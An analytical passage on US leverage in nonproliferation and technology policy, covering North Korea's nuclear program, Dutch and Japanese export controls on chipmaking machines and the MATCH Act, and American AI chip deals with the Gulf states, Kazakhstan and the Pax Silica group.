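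China protected North Korea and traded with it, but did not supply it with a bomb program. In the early 1960s, North Korea asked China and the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons, and both refused, though the Soviet Union agreed to train North Korean scientists and support peaceful nuclear work. China refused again after its own nuclear test in 1964. By the end of the 1970s, North Korea had decided to pursue nuclear weapons on its own.

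North Korea chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so it needed few imports. Its engineers worked from public information about British reactors and a Belgian reprocessing plant. When Washington wanted to stop South Korea's Park Chung-hee from acquiring a French reprocessing plant, it could talk to the supplier, the lender and the buyer, but North Korea had no foreign contract to cancel.

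China's protection mattered most at the UN. In 1993 and 1994, when North Korea was obstructing inspectors, China signaled that it would not support sanctions. It did not want a North Korean bomb, but it feared that the regime would collapse, sending refugees into China and perhaps bringing American troops to its border. The UN imposed no nuclear sanctions until after the 2006 test, and China's trade with North Korea grew dramatically from then until 2014. Because North Korea was isolated from the United States and heavily dependent on China, China had leverage that Washington lacked, but it was mostly unwilling to use it.

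The United States made the most progress with North Korea when it offered something in return. In late 1991 it announced the withdrawal of its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in January 1992 it canceled that year's military exercises there. North Korea then signed an inspection agreement. After a crisis in which Washington seriously considered bombing the reactor, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium program, and the United States promised heavy oil, help in acquiring two power reactors and a move toward normal relations.

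Miller and Narang blame both sides for the collapse of this agreement. The United States delivered oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions, partly because Congress opposed the deal. North Korea began a secret enrichment program with help from A. Q. Khan's network, so Washington's failure to stop Pakistan made the North Korean problem worse. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of cheating, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor.

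The strongest UN sanctions, imposed in 2017, banned imports of North Korean coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited the country's oil purchases. By then North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it might have as many as 60 nuclear weapons. Like the Pressler cutoff, these sanctions pressed a government to give up a nuclear capability it already had.

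38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that scholars give too much weight to American policy failures and too little to whether states in the region are willing to act against a nuclear program. The record of military strikes lends this some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before it attacked Iran, while South Korea, whose capital is within range of the North's artillery, never attacked the reactor at Yongbyon. But force and threats of force have had mixed results. Miller and Narang conclude that North Korea took the American threat seriously in 1994 and probably in 2003. It accepted a freeze in 1994 in return for large inducements, but carried on with its program in 2003, when none were on offer.

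### Isolation and determination

Iran and North Korea may have been hard to coerce because they were isolated, or they may have accepted isolation because they were determined to have a nuclear program. If the second explanation is right, more trade with them would have given Washington little leverage.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held an extreme version of the second view. He wrote that no country had been able to stop another that was "determined" to get the bomb. Miller and Narang object that nobody can measure determination. People infer it from whether a state succeeded, so no case could prove the theory wrong.

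The order of events is a better guide, and it differs between the two countries. Decades before the UN imposed nuclear sanctions, North Korea picked a reactor it could build without imports. Its self-reliance was partly a deliberate defense against pressure. Iran's isolation came first. It broke with the United States in a revolution that had little to do with nuclear weapons, and its nuclear program languished afterward.

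Isolation and nuclear ambition can also have a common cause. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that some governments stay in power by keeping their economies closed, because state agencies and protected industries benefit from the lack of competition. Such governments have less to lose from sanctions, and their supporters may even gain. North Korea fits this argument well. In the 1990s, famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, perhaps millions, while the regime kept devoting extraordinary resources to its nuclear program.

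Pakistan and France show that a state can be determined to build a bomb without being isolated. Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb badly enough to defy two aid cutoffs, yet they took American money whenever it was available. Even the isolated states made concessions when they expected substantial benefits in return. North Korea froze its reactor for eight years, and Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. This suggests that neither was determined to build a bomb whatever the consequences.

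American policy caused some of the isolation. The Pressler cutoff of Pakistan in 1990 and the trade ban on Iran in 1995 used up most of what Washington could have threatened to withhold later. In May 1998, when Pakistan was deciding whether to answer India's nuclear tests with its own, President Bill Clinton had so little left to take away that he had to offer new aid and the release of the F-16s.

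## The Netherlands and Japan: export controls on chipmaking machines, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China, much as it pressed France and West Germany in the 1970s to give up sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries rely on American military protection, and their toolmakers rely on American parts, so the United States has a lot it can withhold from them. But it is also asking them to give up much more, because the Dutch company ASML could lose billions of dollars in Chinese sales, whereas the South Korean plant was worth little to its French supplier.

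### What ASML and Tokyo Electron make

ASML's lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer covered with a light-sensitive chemical. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and use longer wavelengths, 193 nanometers in the best ones, so they print coarser patterns. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Nikon in Japan also makes immersion machines, but ASML sells the great majority.

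A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine. This is slower and spoils more chips, but Chinese factories have made phone and AI processors this way. China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). Since 2022, Washington and The Hague have argued mostly about DUV machines.

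Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sells machines for the steps before and after the exposure. It has around 90 percent of the world market for the equipment that coats wafers with the light-sensitive chemical and then develops the pattern. It also makes machines that lay thin films on the wafer and etch patterns into them, competing with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. If the United States restricts those two companies' sales to China and Japan does not restrict Tokyo Electron's, Tokyo Electron can take over their Chinese customers.

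### From one license to a joint arrangement

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to China. The first Trump administration wanted to stop the shipment but had no clear legal power to stop it. American export law generally covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if American content exceeded 25 percent of its value, and this one reportedly fell short. So American officials lobbied the Dutch. Reuters reported in January 2020 that they had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the risks of the sale when he visited the White House the previous July. The Dutch government did not renew the license, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

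In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to do the same, so American toolmakers lost business that their foreign rivals could keep. In late January 2023 the three governments reached an arrangement but did not publish its terms.

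In March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). Companies would need a license to export the most advanced immersion machines and some equipment for depositing thin films. She said the controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter mentions talks with "international partners" without naming the United States or China. It does name Russia, which could block a wider agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinates export controls by consensus.

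At the end of March, Japan announced its own controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It did not name China either, and its trade minister said the measures were not aimed at any particular country. They took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

By then Washington was finding ways around the legal problem it had faced in 2018. The foreign direct product rule lets it claim authority over a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and sells to a Chinese customer. The process works like this:

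1. ASML builds a machine with some American inputs. For example, it owns Cymer, a company in San Diego that makes light sources for lithography. The machine also contains many chips, and nearly every chip factory in the world uses American tools or software.
2. The US Commerce Department issues a rule that brings foreign-made machines under American export law if American technology or software helped to produce them or the chips inside them. A related rule can cover a machine that contains any controlled American part, however small its share of the value.
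3. The rule requires an American license when the machine is going to certain places, such as a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The same machine can go to a factory in Taiwan without one.
4. ASML applies for a license, and the Commerce Department refuses.
5. If ASML ships the machine anyway, the United States can fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

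ASML would find it very hard to avoid US export controls by redesigning its machines, because it would have to replace the ordinary chips in them as well as the American parts. But cutting off ASML's supply of these components would also hurt the United States, since American chip designers need the factories that use ASML's machines.

When using this power, Washington has usually exempted countries that control the same goods themselves. In October 2023 it claimed authority over exports of two more of ASML's immersion models to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines had very little American content. The claim did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its control list, and ASML then applied for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington.

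In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials were warning both allies that the United States might apply the rule much more broadly if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. The United States issued a broader rule in December, but it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. South Korea and Taiwan, which also make chipmaking equipment, were not exempt.

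The exemption is a reward because an exempt government decides which sales to allow, and its companies do not need Washington's permission. It is also a threat because Washington can take a country off the list. This one rule contains both the threat and the assurance, whereas in the nuclear cases American officials had to say what they would do if an ally refused and what they would do if it complied.

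### Servicing

The arrangement left a gap in the rules on servicing that annoyed American companies and members of Congress. ChinaTalk explains that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, including machines they could no longer sell there. Both companies keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

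A sales ban leaves the machines China already owns running, but a supplier can still withhold servicing after delivery, as it can with reactor fuel. In the 2024–25 parliamentary session, a Dutch politician asked about possibly letting export licenses for machine parts expire, according to Tweede Kamer records.

Experts disagree about how much damage this would do. Some have told ChinaTalk or suggested elsewhere that all the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who do the work in China are Chinese and could continue under another employer. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, though China's RSLaser might be able to take their place.

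### The MATCH Act

American policy on these machines has barely changed since December 2024, and Trump's second administration has considered loosening controls. In response, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Senators introduced a companion bill. The House text sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law.

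| Time after enactment | What the text as introduced requires |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Officials list the machines and the Chinese factories that the law covers |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks and name the allies that have not matched American controls |
| 150 days | They certify that every ally has matched the controls, or list those that have not and extend American controls to them |
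| Up to 240 days | The latest deadline, if officials use a one-time waiver |
| 5 years | The law expires |

The bill applies to any "allied supplier country" and does not name the Netherlands or Japan. The term means a country that makes the equipment and is not on a list of countries of concern, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The Commerce and State Departments would run the process.

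Allies would have to adopt two sets of controls. The first would ban sales of certain machines to anyone in China, whatever the buyer planned to make. It would cover all immersion DUV machines regardless of performance, everything that already needs an American license, and several specialized tools for etching and for depositing materials such as cobalt. More generally, it would cover equipment that China cannot yet produce in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The second would ban almost all sales and servicing for particular factories, including Chinese factories that make advanced chips and every facility belonging to CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies would mostly be exempt.

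The broad definition of servicing includes installation, repair, training, software updates and troubleshooting, whether an engineer works on site or remotely.

If an ally does not match these controls in time, the bill would require officials to extend American controls to the ally's exports. They could claim authority over the machines directly, restrict the use of essential parts that American law already covers, or both. The bill would reach machines with any controlled American content, and machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. These definitions would very likely cover every modern lithography machine.

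This makes the threat more believable than most threats in the nuclear cases. Presidents repeatedly used waivers to continue aid to Pakistan, but the MATCH Act allows one waiver of at most 90 days, and only if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching the controls. The administration could also tell allies that Congress had left it no choice, as American diplomats did in Seoul when Congress was holding up the reactor loan. ChinaTalk adds that the administration could tell Beijing the same thing.

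The assurance to allies is weaker. An ally that matched the controls on time would keep its own licensing, but if it matched them late, the text says only that US officials "may" lift their controls. If the ally later relaxed its rules, US officials would have to restore those controls within 60 days. The servicing rule could also cover countries that meet the deadline. If the Netherlands complied and Japan did not, Dutch engineers might need US licenses until officials chose to exempt them. The House text calls for a briefing on possible incentives but offers allies nothing for their lost sales. The Senate version emphasizes incentives more, though ChinaTalk finds no real difference in substance.

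### Into the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in the spring. Tom's Hardware reported that an amendment had removed a blanket ban on tools for cryogenic etching, which carves chips at very low temperatures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by mid-July lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, and that Beijing was denouncing the move. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

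House and Senate leaders then agreed to include all three measures. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He had not signaled support for the measures before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December.

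Negotiators softened the servicing rules. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The original text also provided for licenses but required officials to refuse them. The change therefore gives the administration some discretion, which it could use in bargaining with the Dutch, the Japanese or the Chinese.

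If Trump signed the act at the end of December, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full waiver. Meeting it would be difficult but possible, since in 2023 Japan took just under four months to bring announced controls into force and the Netherlands took almost six.

### Dutch opposition

The Dutch government objects more to the United States deciding on export controls than to the controls themselves. In written answers to parliament in May, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' security concerns about exports of advanced chip technology. But he opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders because every country was responsible for its own export laws. He and the prime minister had already made this point in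 Washington during a visit by the Dutch king and queen.

Sjoerdsma also pointed out that Dutch controls follow EU rules, under which officials judge each application on its merits and do not single out countries. The MATCH Act calls for automatic refusals for China. Dutch officials could probably satisfy both by refusing every application to export to China one by one, since the bill allows any controls with "the same practical effect". It is unclear whether a Dutch court would accept this.

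Dutch opposition became more vocal as the bill advanced. In June Sjoerdsma took his concerns to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). On 26 November he told members of parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The same day, parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026).

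Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes as unusual. Parliament argued in its letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet was also writing to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

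The government has also become more willing to talk about retaliation. Asked in June whether European law could protect companies from the bill, Sjoerdsma (2026) said such tools existed but would not speculate about using them. In November he said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. This account comes from *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg.

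ChinaTalk cites an earlier case in which European resistance worked. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. But those governments thought the pipeline was vital to their energy supply, while ASML's Chinese sales, though very important to the company and its suppliers, are hardly vital in that sense. The Netherlands also already accepts some American authority over exports of chipmaking machines, by tacitly letting Washington use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling of banned machines through other countries.

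### The money and the substitutes

China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. The Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The falling share suggests, though, that ASML depends less on China than it did. Demand for AI has kept orders from chip factories elsewhere high.

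ASML argues that the bill would also defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Critics of American sanctions share this worry. ASML has an obvious interest in making the argument, but it could still be right.

The effect of new curbs is harder to judge because China is already building its own machines. Chiu says China's leading chipmakers may receive a domestic immersion machine by the end of 2026, although such machines are not ready for production. Contrary to Dassen, Chiu argues that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's development of its own machines. Both could be right, because losing ASML would give Chinese factories more reason to buy unproven local machines but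 could also deprive Chinese engineers of working equipment and expertise to learn from.

China's progress also varies by type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though China would struggle to make enough of them quickly. It finds no comparable Chinese substitute for ASML's lithography machines, and losing them might stop advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years. Dassen's warning is therefore more convincing for Tokyo Electron's business than for ASML's.

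### Japan between Washington and Beijing

The Japanese government's view of the MATCH Act is harder to establish than the Dutch government's. Japan shares more of Washington's fear of China than the Netherlands does, but it is also more exposed to Chinese retaliation. China accounted for about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025, a larger share than at ASML. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. Toyota reportedly worried that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

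China has since used such measures against Japan, though over a different dispute. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 40 Japanese organizations on export control and watch lists (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it required importers to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent on a Japanese chemical used in chipmaking (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Beijing called the deposits a response to unfairly low prices.

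These measures may have weakened China's influence over Japan's decision on the machines. If Japan expects China to keep punishing it over Taiwan whatever it decides about the machines, it has less to gain by leaving Tokyo Electron's exports unrestricted. But China could still do Japan much more harm than it has so far, particularly by restricting mineral exports.

### What moved each government

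No public evidence shows that Washington threatened to withdraw troops or end an alliance over chipmaking machines. Japan still had military reasons to cooperate. It worries about China and depends on the United States, whose more than 50,000 troops in Japan help protect it from China, among other threats. The Netherlands is much farther from China and depends on the United States mainly for defense against Russia. A Dutch government might give way on chipmaking machines to protect the wider alliance, but it would be unlikely to say so in a letter to parliament.

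Washington apparently lacked the legal authority to use American parts as leverage when the EUV license lapsed in 2019, so those parts cannot explain the first Dutch concession. Concern about China's military and a wish for good relations with Washington are better explanations. The reasons for the 2023 controls are less clear. Schreinemacher presented them in her letter as a Dutch security decision, but they came within weeks of the three-country arrangement, and a government that has given way to an ally has good reason to call the decision its own. Shared concern probably explains much of the willingness to restrict the best machines, and American pressure probably explains the timing.

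The foreign direct product rule and related rules had their clearest effect in September 2024, when the Netherlands took over licensing for machines whose export the United States already controlled. The change cost ASML little and returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government. The MATCH Act calls for a much larger concession and leaves the Dutch very little of the discretion that made the earlier one attractive.

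China has pressed the Dutch as well. A March 2023 headline in *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported a Chinese warning to the cabinet over ASML. The minister responded in a second Tweede Kamer letter (2023). In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's chips and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order the next month.

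A newer Chinese decree allows Beijing to list and punish foreign companies that help enforce another country's laws outside that country's borders, as Sjoerdsma told parliament in June. ASML would probably risk more under this decree by obeying an American ban than a Dutch one. If the MATCH Act passes, this difference gives the Dutch government another reason to write the controls itself.

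## American chips and cloud for partners: the Gulf deals and Pax Silica

The United States supplies chips and cloud services that the Gulf states and Kazakhstan want for their own AI industries, and it can withhold them. With the Netherlands and Japan, it wanted the two countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

### The American share

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips now running in data centers, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks only one other designer, China's Huawei.

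American companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four biggest owners at the end of 2025. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts the American share of the most advanced AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at less than 5. All other countries, including the Gulf states, share about 5 percent.

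In cloud services, Amazon had 26 percent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, while China's Alibaba had 4 (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). These figures include sales inside the United States, so they are only a rough guide to foreign dependence. Dependence is clearer in Europe, where the same three companies held 70 percent of the market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share had fallen from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 percent each.

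European customers can find substitutes for some of these services. A company can move its files from Amazon to a local provider, at some cost. But if it runs AI there, the local provider will almost certainly use American-designed chips too.

### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

In 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 had close ties to both the United States and China. It used Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, and owned stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which created TikTok. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. That year the US government began requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, so G42 then needed American approval to buy Nvidia's best processors.

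American officials wanted G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. By February the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and put its own president, Brad Smith, on the board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud.

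No equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency existed to check these promises, so the two governments relied heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding security agreement they had worked out with both governments. Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke it. Microsoft also operated the data center that received the chips. Its export license reportedly required it to keep out people working for Chinese organizations, among others. Each new batch of chips needed a license, which gave Washington a regular chance to stop the exports.

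Inspectors can check whether a company has removed its Huawei servers more easily than they can trace its money and expertise. G42's Chinese holdings reportedly passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that is also in Sheikh Tahnoun's business network. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before Microsoft transferred more technology.

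The prospect of losing American chips still best explains what G42 did, partly because a different American offer had failed. Washington had agreed to sell the UAE F-35 fighters but wanted the country to limit Huawei's role in its telephone network. The Emiratis suspended those talks in December 2021, the same month they ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. They had no such alternative to Nvidia's chips. The demand on G42 was also easier to accept because it applied to one company's equipment rather than a national network.

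### The rule that ranked countries

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to replace this kind of bargaining with a general system. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, could buy American AI chips almost freely.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could not buy advanced chips at all.
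- Everyone else, roughly 120 countries, could buy a limited quantity. This group included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Poland.

The standard limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance" over three years. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equaled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. American cloud companies could apply to build beyond the limits, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the eighteen allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

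The rule set out in advance what governments could have and what they had to do to get more. But it also showed 120 of them that Washington did not fully trust them. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says one objection was to keeping partners at least a generation behind the best technology. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, arguing that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. Earlier license requirements remained, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed American permission, but they could now negotiate over quantities that the rule would have fixed.

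### The Emirati and Saudi deals

President Donald Trump visited the Gulf that same week. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. G42 would build a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and other American companies taking part in the first gigawatt. The UAE promised to prevent chips from being diverted and to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own new ones.

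In Saudi Arabia the buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips and buy several hundred thousand over five years. By November 2025 it was planning to install up to 600,000 within three years.

Licenses came much more slowly than the announcements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly held back approvals for the UAE until it had made progress on its promised investments in the United States.

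| Buyer | Announced plan | Licenses in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent |
| American companies in the UAE | About 400,000 chips a year | For Microsoft, computing power equal to 60,400 A100s |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent |

Microsoft uses the A100, an old Nvidia chip, as a unit of measurement. It was importing the far more powerful GB300, so the number of physical chips was much smaller than the A100 figure. G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements.

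These licenses covered a small fraction of the planned chips but exceeded the Biden administration's limits. A GB300 is roughly equivalent to two and a half H100s, so G42's license alone allowed the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule's standard limit for the whole UAE was 50,000 over three years.

In 2024 Washington mainly wanted G42 to remove Chinese equipment, but in 2025 it also wanted investment, which gave the UAE some leverage of its own. The Gulf states have money and energy that American AI companies need, and a president who has announced a trade deal does not want it to collapse.

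Private business dealings may also have helped the Emiratis. In May 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, was using $2 billion of a digital currency to buy into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The currency came from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. A *New York Times* investigation found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded the chip deal for the investment, and the White House denied a connection.

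The 2026 war with Iran then made American protection more important. That June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the UAE's courage in an "incredibly trying time" and promised to reaffirm the relationship, The National (2026) reported. Data centers could add to the danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see them as a way to harm a rival.

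### What Pax Silica members sign

Helberg also leads Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group had 25 signatories by August 2026, including the UAE and India.

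Members sign a short declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full. They say they will cooperate on investment and supply chains, coordinate the protection of sensitive technology, and seek to build only data centers and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no quantities, deadlines or penalties, and it does not name China or forbid members to join other groups. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

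Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because Washington is now offering access and has not yet attached license requirements to the offer. Members still need any license that existing American law requires. The Atlantic Council reports that they get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but that their own companies appear ineligible for the export packages the Commerce Department is organizing. That makes the offer less attractive to countries that want to sell technology as well as buy it.

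In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the group but found few tangible results after its second summit in June 2026. He mentions a training program with Stanford University, a customs and logistics project in Panama, and a proposed investment fund involving Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala.

At that summit, 35 countries, some of them outside Pax Silica, signed a separate statement on AI. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. So Washington is using the group to influence its partners' AI laws as well as their dealings with China.

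### The letter of August 2026

In July 2026 China founded a group of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member governments and headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan, one of the members, had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier.

In mid-August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to exclude countries from its coalition if they also joined China's. Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from the letter. The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked" documents. But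 according to Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026), an American official defended the reasoning, doubting that a country can be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to promote a competing one.

China replied that forcing countries to choose would hinder global progress and serve nobody's interests, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups and was the only country that did. In November a newspaper in Kazakhstan's capital published an opinion article called *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026).

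Kazakhstan has a lot to lose if American supplies stop. Both its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export license. Kazakhstan and an American developer, Firebird, are planning a $10 billion data center site that would have 100,000 processors and also use Nvidia chips. But the draft letter, as reported, threatened only exclusion from the coalition, which has delivered little so far. A threat to refuse export licenses would be far more serious. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, Kazakh companies signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local business to build a data center, so the dispute had not stopped work on the project.

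Washington also wants Kazakhstan's minerals so that it can rely less on China's. For *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, Haidar (2026) interviewed the Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who thinks his country is unlikely to give up working with China on AI. He expects much to depend on whether Washington makes alignment a condition of continued partnership.
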